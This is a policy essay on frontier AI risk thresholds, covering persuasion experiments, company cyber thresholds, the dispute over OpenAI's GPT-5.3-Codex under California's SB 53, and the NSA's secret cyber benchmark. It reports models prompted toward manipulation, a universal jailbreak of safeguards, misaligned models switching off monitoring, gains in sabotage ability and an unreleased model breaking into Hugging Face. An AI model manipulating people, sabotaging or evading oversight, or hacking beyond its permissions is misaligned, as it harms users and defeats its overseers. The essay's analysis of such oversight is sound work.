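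The outcomes of persuasion are hard to count because they can be spread over many people. Suppose ten million people vote in an election, one in 20 of them talks to a persuasive model, and the model gets 5% of those to switch sides. Those 25,000 voters would change the margin between two candidates by 50,000 votes, or half a percentage point, which would decide a very close election but not most others. Few of the 25,000 could point to an injury, and some might have changed their minds anyway. The same model could be harmless or decisive depending on its reach and the closeness of the race, which a test of the model doesn't measure.

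### What the experiments measured

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, the team measured how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

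Hackenburg and colleagues found that training and prompting affected persuasiveness more than model size or tailoring messages to the individual, which many people worry about. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. These gains are relative, so a 51% increase would turn a shift of 6 points on a 100-point scale into one of about 9. The methods worked by getting models to make better use of information, but where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

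These results support both sides of the argument over OpenAI's decision. They show that researchers can measure persuasion reliably in large samples, which weakens the claim that it is too vague to test. But if training and prompting matter more than size, someone could make a fairly small model very persuasive, and a framework that covers only the most advanced models would miss it. To find the upper limit of a model's persuasive ability, a developer would also have to train a persuasive version of it.

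Google DeepMind's studies come closer to its own threshold because they measured behavior as well as belief. Akbulut and colleagues reported nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or read cards that favored one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of moving participants in a particular direction. In one version they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive. Afterwards participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or donating part of a $3 bonus. The researchers had invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements involved.

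On public policy, the model changed beliefs and increased willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but telling it to manipulate made no significant difference. In finance, it also had more effect than the cards on beliefs and on whether people staked their own bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen. Its results were weakest in health, where the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference, so a test in Britain may reveal little about the model's effect elsewhere.

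An AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's responses on public policy with instructions to use them, and in 8.8% without. But the frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. This limits the value of automated tests that count tactics but cannot measure their effect on a person. The count covered eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, but not ordinary factual errors. Since Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy fell as persuasion rose, a model could score well on such a test and still mislead people.

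Neither team's work could show that a model had crossed Google's threshold. The experiments can establish that a model changes minds more than written material does, but researchers cannot ethically cause severe harm to test whether a model's persuasion leads to it. King cautions that behavior in Google's controlled studies does not necessarily predict behavior in the real world.

Google deals with this gap by setting an alert threshold on its experimental results. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes a smaller study of 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures but did not do significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold. Google did not give the threshold's value, so outsiders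 cannot tell how large an effect would have reached it.

OpenAI's old scale would have been easier to apply, because researchers can compare a model with human persuaders. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. Those results suggest some models have passed the Medium level, which described models that matched typical human content in persuasiveness. Whether any has reached High depends on how persuasive a "country-wide change agent" is.

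Two other studies from 2026 address narrower weaknesses in this research. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared chatbots from four developers on the same political issues and, on immigration, included a video of a human advocate. The video lasted at most a minute, so it is a weak substitute for a skilled campaigner. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, models tried to get people to sign real UK petitions without revealing this aim, while a control group discussed neutral topics such as recycling. The study found that AI can prompt political action, which makes it harder to dismiss earlier results as mere changes in survey answers, but signing a petition is much less serious than the severe harms at issue.

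### Which tests stopped and which started

Under its old framework, OpenAI published findings for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Its next system card, for o3 and o4-mini, came out on April 16, 2025, the day after OpenAI revised the framework. That card covered the three remaining tracked categories and had no persuasion rating. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, but under the revised framework it promises to publish test results only for tracked categories. Outsiders can therefore no longer count on having a persuasion score to compare across models.

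Google, by contrast, added persuasion risks to its framework. The first version, in 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google added manipulation in September 2025, and two months later the Gemini 3 Pro report included a chapter on it. Besides the study with human participants, Google ran simulated conversations, in which the model used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers.

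Google's researchers had published a classification of manipulative AI behavior in 2024, before the threshold existed. The threshold gave the company a reason to run the tests before a release and publish a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro also came out before the threshold, and Google included it in the 2025 study to compare it with its successor.

### Changes by December 2026

Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026 but kept the wording of the manipulation threshold and its exploratory label. It slightly raised the recommended security for the weights of models that reach the threshold, to guard against insiders and attackers without state backing. It added a lower tier for CBRN weapons but not for manipulation, where one might have been more useful because the evidence so far shows modest effects on many people and no catastrophe.

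OpenAI is rewriting its framework but has not changed its tracked categories. Constantin attributes the rewrite to two events, neither involving persuasion: Astra may have reached the Critical level for cyberattack, and another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, one of the tools it now relies on to address persuasion, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

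The larger change at OpenAI came from European rules. The company signed the Code of Practice, so it has to assess harmful manipulation even though its Preparedness Framework does not track it. The Code lets OpenAI decide how much manipulation is acceptable.

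## Cyberattack thresholds and the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

Cyberattack is a less disputed hazard category than persuasion. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member company had a safety framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk by February 2026. The companies disagree about how good at hacking a model must be before it counts as dangerous. The exact wording of their frameworks now has legal weight because a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it since January 2026. Within weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking it by ignoring one line of its own framework.

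### How the public thresholds differ

Hacking involves two kinds of skill. The first is finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. The second skill is carrying out a whole attack, which means getting into a network, moving through it without setting off alarms, and stealing or destroying something.

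The table shows how six companies worded their thresholds as of January 2026. The US National Security Agency has its own threshold, which relies on a classified benchmark.

| Threshold | Finding and exploiting flaws | Carrying out whole attacks | Who gets the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates this for "operationally relevant" flaws, or... | ...automates this against "reasonably hardened" targets | Not specified |
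| OpenAI, Critical | Makes working zero-day exploits of all severities for many hardened critical systems, or... | ...plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | Not specified (the model does the work) |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Not separated | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | For example, finds new chains of zero-day exploits | For example, runs extensive intrusions that are hard to detect | Not specified |
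| Amazon | Finds new, high-value flaws and automates exploits for them | Not covered | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| Meta | Cyber 2: finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software | Cyber 1: breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | Not specified (the model does the work) |
| Microsoft, Critical | Helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or... | ...helps a well-funded expert carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | Novices and experts |

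A model that is excellent at finding flaws but needs a person to run the attack could cross Amazon's threshold and OpenAI's High level without reaching Meta's Cyber 1. Google DeepMind bases its threshold on expected harm, as it does for manipulation, so the threshold doesn't depend on whether a person runs the attack. However, outsiders cannot easily check whether a model has met such a threshold. Meta also has a third level, for fraud and scams that cause widespread economic damage.

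*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, lists Anthropic's 2025 wording without a risk level. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, but the company has risk tiers for cyber offense in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53.

The Forum found broad agreement on two dangers: models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that attack without human help. Most frameworks, with Microsoft's as the main exception, leave out highly skilled, well-funded attackers, although the Forum accepts that they may be able to do the most harm.

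Jackson and colleagues describe two incidents that suggest this gap is serious. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Most thresholds focus on people like the criminal, but the state-sponsored group was probably more dangerous.

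OpenAI's High level does not specify a user, so it could in principle cover experts, but a model reaches it only by "automating" something. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an internet forum, pointed out that models might make human hackers far more effective before they automate anything. It also called the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high.

Defensive use complicates every cyber threshold, because finding a flaw is as useful for fixing it as for exploiting it. Most of the companies still define their thresholds by what an attacker could do, and consider defenders when they choose safeguards. OpenAI, for example, gives vetted security professionals more access to risky functions. Meta considers defenders in the threshold itself, since a model reaches Cyber 2 only if it can exploit flaws before defenders find and patch them. A model could therefore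 fall back below Meta's threshold if defenders got faster, without the model changing.

Many of the terms in these thresholds are loosely defined. Several companies refer to "hardened" or "best-practice" targets, but the Forum found little agreement on what good security practice is. OpenAI's High level covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" but sets no baseline year, whereas its biological threshold compares models with the tools of 2021. As attackers adopt AI, fewer bottlenecks will remain for the next model to remove. OpenAI has also restated its own Critical threshold differently. When it announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical, it described a model that finds and exploits flaws "without a person guiding each step". The framework's phrase, "without human intervention", is stricter and fewer models would meet it, so the looser reading was more cautious in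 this case.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that company thresholds are fragmented and only weakly connected to evidence. They want numerical thresholds, so that a developer can tell when a model is getting close. They propose calculating them with Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probabilities about the model and the wider world that analysts update as evidence comes in. The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates why that might help.

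### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It used one test for each skill and set a passing score in advance. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests are easier than real attacks.

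GPT-5.3-Codex improved unevenly on its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It solved 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 8 for the older model, where a scenario counted as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. It did no better on a set of professional hacking puzzles. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the consistency required for High, but the new model scored 90% on the consistency test and the old one 87%. That difference is about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran, so the decision may have depended partly on a very small change.

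GPT-5.3-Codex had less striking results in tests by Irregular, an outside security company. It solved none of the challenges that tested planning and executing multi-stage attacks. In two of three other groups of challenges, it scored below GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had not treated as High, although Irregular ran the two models with different software.

A Bayesian calculation can combine such mixed results. Suppose experts initially see a 30% chance that a model can automate attacks on hardened networks. A model with this ability would pass the developer's tests 90% of the time, and one without it would still pass 40% of the time because the tests are too easy. After a pass, the probability rises to

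(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 49%.

Now suppose the model fails a harder outside test, which a capable model would fail 30% of the time and an incapable one 95% of the time. The probability that it has the dangerous ability falls to 23%. A company that acts only when that probability is above 50% would leave the model below the threshold, while a company that acts unless it is below 5% would treat the model as High. These figures are invented, and real ones would depend heavily on expert judgment. But publishing the real ones would let outsiders see whether two companies disagree about the evidence or about how cautious to be.

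As a precaution, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with the High level. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. The UK AI Security Institute needed only about 10 hours of manual testing to develop a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting around the safeguards that works on many different requests. But the Midas Project's allegation was about another kind of safeguard.

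### The disputed line

OpenAI's framework covers both misuse by people and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. A misaligned model that is good at hacking could, for example, switch off the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it. This could happen inside the company before any customer had access to the model.

The framework has a table with a row for High cyber capability. One column of that row describes two risks. The first is that automated attacks could give attackers an advantage over defenders. The second is that a model could bypass OpenAI's own controls, and the description of this risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction. The next column lists safeguards, including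 the line in dispute:

"Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment ... for large-scale internal deployment"

The Midas Project takes this line literally. The group argued that OpenAI needed those safeguards because it treated the model as High in cyber, and that it did not appear to have them. The system card supports the claim that the safeguards were lacking. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of Codex only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this did not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for a report on internal safeguards.

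OpenAI reads the line together with the risk described beside it, so that a model needs the safeguards only if it has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. In the system card, the company said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in indirect tests, that OpenAI's internal experts agreed, and that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

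Some evidence supports OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard responds to a particular risk, and the only risk that mentions autonomy is that of a model bypassing OpenAI's controls. It is plausible that OpenAI meant this all along.

The text as a whole still favors the Midas Project. The line begins with "Require" and applies only to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have added autonomy as another condition but didn't. OpenAI's reading, that the line covers only models with long-range autonomy, also makes it nearly redundant, because the framework's entry for long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. If the line applies to every model that is High in cyber, it has an obvious purpose, and this would explain why the row for biological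 weapons has no such line.

The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer can make to show that it is safe from a misaligned model. OpenAI could therefore have met the requirement by writing a safeguards report arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. Under OpenAI's own rules, lack of autonomy looks more like a way to satisfy the requirement than a reason to skip it.

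Other readers reached the same conclusion. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the dispute, that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also agreed with this conclusion.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its evidence that the model lacked autonomy was weak. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and the system card includes signs of autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model, saw it keep making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also wrote that the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

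OpenAI also used two standards of proof in one document. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model could automate whole attacks, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. Automating a whole attack on a well-defended target involves much of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, although long-range autonomy can also require tricking people. If OpenAI had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to both abilities, it would probably have added the safeguards.

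Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex had low rates of covert deception, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency toward misalignment. But Apollo also found that the model was better at sabotage than any it had tested before. OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied on what the model was unable to do, and Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments of that kind.

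### How SB 53 makes a company's wording binding

SB 53 does not set a cyber threshold. It requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by deaths and property damage. The developer may not make misleading statements about its compliance with the framework. If the state believes a developer has broken its own rules, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, and a court would compare the developer's conduct with its framework.

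OpenAI wrote the disputed line in April 2025, when following it was voluntary. It had become legally binding by February 2026 if, as the Midas Project assumed, the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 obliged OpenAI to follow. To win a case, the Attorney General would have had to prove that this was the right document, that the line applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and that OpenAI had used the model internally on a large scale without the required safeguards. The last point might have been the easiest to prove, because OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as an internally deployed model and did not argue in the system card that the deployment was too small to count.

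Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so the Midas Project could publicize its allegation but could not sue. Gallagher gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Nolan reported that the total could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. SB 53 also designates no one to settle a disagreement about a framework's meaning before the developer releases the model.

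The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny any investigation into the allegation. No lawsuit, fine or public finding about GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December. OpenAI's reading stands for now, although no court or regulator has endorsed it. The disputed line also seems unchanged, since OpenAI has not yet published the clearer version it promised.

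California is investigating OpenAI over a separate incident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But SB 53 did not cover the break-in, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, told Pho that leaving such an incident out was a mistake.

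The Hugging Face incident involved a different model, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous GPT-5.3-Codex was. But it makes the disputed line look more important, because the line was meant to deal with skilled hacking by a model that OpenAI was using internally. The incident also led to another argument about wording, this time over OpenAI's definition of Critical, the level that calls for a halt to development. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in July that the model involved appeared to meet that definition.

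It is easier to check whether a company has published a required document than whether it has followed it, because anyone can see if the document exists without interpreting what the company meant. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project has since argued that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, may have broken the law by failing to publish transparency information.

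### The incentive to promise less

A law that holds companies to the wording of their own rules gives them a reason to make those rules less demanding. A company can set a threshold so high that its models rarely reach it, describe it so vaguely that nobody can prove a model has crossed it, or avoid tying any particular safeguard to it.

In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the developer of Grok, then called xAI, showed the risk of setting a precise limit. According to Gallagher, its framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Critics could identify the conflict immediately because the rule contained a number. This would have been much harder if the company had promised to deploy only "sufficiently honest" models.

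OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved their legal commitments into separate documents. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework would continue to include practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI names the new document as its official framework under SB 53. The document's second and third cyber tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word, but OpenAI attaches no fixed safeguards to either tier and promises only to tailor safeguards "as appropriate". It contains no equivalent of the disputed line, and OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document. If the same dispute arose today, the Attorney General would find it harder to argue that OpenAI had broken the law.

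Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

A separate document also has more innocent explanations. California and the EU define serious harm differently from OpenAI, and the company's new framework covers some harms that the Preparedness Framework does not track. So the timing does not prove that either company was trying to weaken its obligations. Still, both companies' more detailed promises ended up in documents that they do not present as their legal frameworks.

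The law may also discourage companies from choosing a higher risk classification as a precaution. OpenAI exposed itself to the Midas Project's allegation by treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it was unsure. If it had decided that the evidence was insufficient, the misalignment line would not have applied under either reading. Companies already have commercial reasons to make that choice, and legal liability adds another. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

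The fines are probably too small to matter much. Gallagher reports annual revenue of nearly $20 billion for Anthropic, which at that rate takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Bad publicity and the cost of an investigation are likely to worry a company more. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by clarifying the line before it released the model.

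Supporters of SB 53's approach argue that legislators should not write technical thresholds for a technology that changes this quickly. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the law's lack of prescription is arguably a strength. He has a point about cyber thresholds, because a legislature that set one in early 2025 might have written it with amateurs in mind and missed the state-sponsored campaign revealed that November. Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write the technical standards, but she wants an independent body, not the companies, to write them.

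New York and Illinois have also passed laws that involve published safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so the same incentive will apply there. But companies do not always want weaker rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). A stricter law would bind OpenAI's competitors too, unlike a strict promise in its own framework.

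## The National Security Agency's classified cyber threshold

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own cyber rules because OpenAI had published them, but the US government's threshold for dangerous hacking ability is secret. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create the threshold. He put it under the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks. A model over the threshold is called a "covered frontier model". By early December 2026 the government had not publicly named one, although records and press reports suggest that officials had been reviewing unreleased models, and delaying some of them, since the summer.

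### What is voluntary and what is not

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to do two things.

The order required the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Read literally, that phrase refers to where the threshold lies, but most commentators assume that the director also decides which models have crossed it. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could design pathogens but was poor at hacking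 would fall outside the order's definition.

Second, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model they are building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organizations that get it early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose these partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a review period just before public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait longer than a month.

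Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models.

| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | NSA director | No |
| Designating a model as covered | NSA director | No |
| Giving the government early access | Developer | Yes |
| Choosing trusted partners | Developer and government together | Yes |
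| Releasing the model | Developer | The order requires no permission |

Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a post by Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A developer may not learn that its model has the label, because the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". However, the NSA cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased model without access to it, so if a developer stays out of the program, the agency may be unable to designate the model until after its release, when it is too late for an early review.

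The label also creates no duties by itself. The order only invites the developer to share the model, whereas the thresholds in company frameworks call for safeguards.

An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review. Trump refused to sign it hours before a planned ceremony in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that under this approach, dangerous models could go unreviewed if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the problems.

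### The framework of August 2026

On August 3, the White House said the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, and an official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. The next day, White House staff went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that uninvited companies and US allies could not see it.

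People briefed on the meetings told reporters that the framework defines a "covered frontier model" as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that it does not restrict them once they are released.

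If these accounts are right, the framework's definition is broader than the order's in one respect and narrower in another. "National security risk" could include biological weapons or other hazards that the NSA's cyber benchmark does not measure. But the framework excludes open models regardless of their capability. An open model can be just as good at hacking as a closed one, and its developer cannot filter requests or withdraw it after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, noted that the exclusion covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. The developers of those models probably would not have volunteered for an NSA review anyway, but the exclusion also applies to American companies that might have.

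According to the leaks, a model under review would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own. That would be a significant restriction, because companies often use new models internally before release, and the disputed line in OpenAI's framework concerned such use. But officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, so a company could have used a model internally for months before the restriction began.

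### Evidence of use since June

The best evidence that the government has treated particular models as covered comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first released 132 pages of records with nearly everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30, it withheld all of another 30 records but had to list them.

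Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. One record is the seven-page framework, dated July 31, and another is a draft executive order from May. The other 28 are notices to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to "a covered model". The list does not name the models, developers or partners.

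Officials seem to have treated GPT-5.6 as a covered model before they had completed the rules for covered models, and possibly before the NSA had set its threshold. The first notice came five weeks before the framework was finished and one day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. Officials cleared the model for a broad launch on about July 8.

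*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that officials had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October. The Commerce Department, whose testing center competes with the NSA in this work, managed the reviews. The NSA's role is less clear. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he would not say which companies were taking part (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

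In October, Trump also set up a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. At its first official meeting on October 15, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. If the task force adopts all of these areas, the federal definition of a dangerous model could extend well beyond the order's cyber threshold. The task force has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to finish its work. No revision of the threshold had become public by early December.

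On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them, say what legal authority officials had used, or say whether any of the models had crossed the NSA's threshold. If the report is accurate, a scheme that began as an offer to developers has become closer to an approval process.

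### Reasons for a secret threshold

People who want to build a hacking tool could train a model on a public benchmark until it did well, or study the tasks to learn which methods of attack the government knows about. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of models' training data. A model that has already seen the answers can score well without having the ability.

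The NSA also has information that AI companies lack about which attacks foreign states are attempting and which defenses are failing, and it can build tests from flaws that nobody has made public. OpenAI's public threshold refers only to "reasonably hardened" targets, while the NSA could test a model against copies of the systems it most needs to protect, but only if it kept the details secret.

VandeHei reported that over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. If a public threshold had covered this ability, designating a model would have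 revealed to every foreign intelligence service which company to target.

The same episode shows the limits of secrecy, because organizations could not prepare for weaker encryption until someone warned them. In early December the NSA published a warning and instructions for moving to stronger methods. All three companies welcomed this.

These arguments justify keeping the test tasks secret, and sometimes the exact threshold, but they are much weaker for the rest of the scheme. The government could publish a one-sentence description of the ability it is worried about, as OpenAI does for its Critical level, without revealing any tasks. It could also publish the rules for a review, the qualifications for trusted partners and, after release, the names of designated models, none of which would help someone attack a network.

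The administration has not been consistent about whether the framework needs to be secret. In August, a White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified, which implied that at least part of the framework was. In October, the government withheld the whole document under several exemptions, including one that applies only to properly classified information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government withheld it despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. No court appears to have ruled on whether the document qualifies.

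### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake.

Mistakes are likely for any model near the threshold. Suppose the NSA designates a model if it solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and one model can solve 45% of tasks of that kind. It would still score 50 or more by luck about 18% of the time. A second test with new tasks would reduce the chance of the same error in both tests to about 3%, but the developer would need to know the score to ask for one, and under the order it may never see it.

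AI companies also write their own thresholds and judge their own models, but they publish the wording and many of the results, which critics such as Mowshowitz and the Midas Project can examine. Critics of the NSA have no similar material. The order requires the director to consult other agencies, but the director can ignore their advice.

The NSA also has an interest in where the threshold is set, because it wants to use the models. According to Defense One, it has been experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. With a low threshold, the government would get more models before anyone else. There is no evidence that this interest has influenced the NSA's decisions, but that is impossible to check because the threshold is secret.

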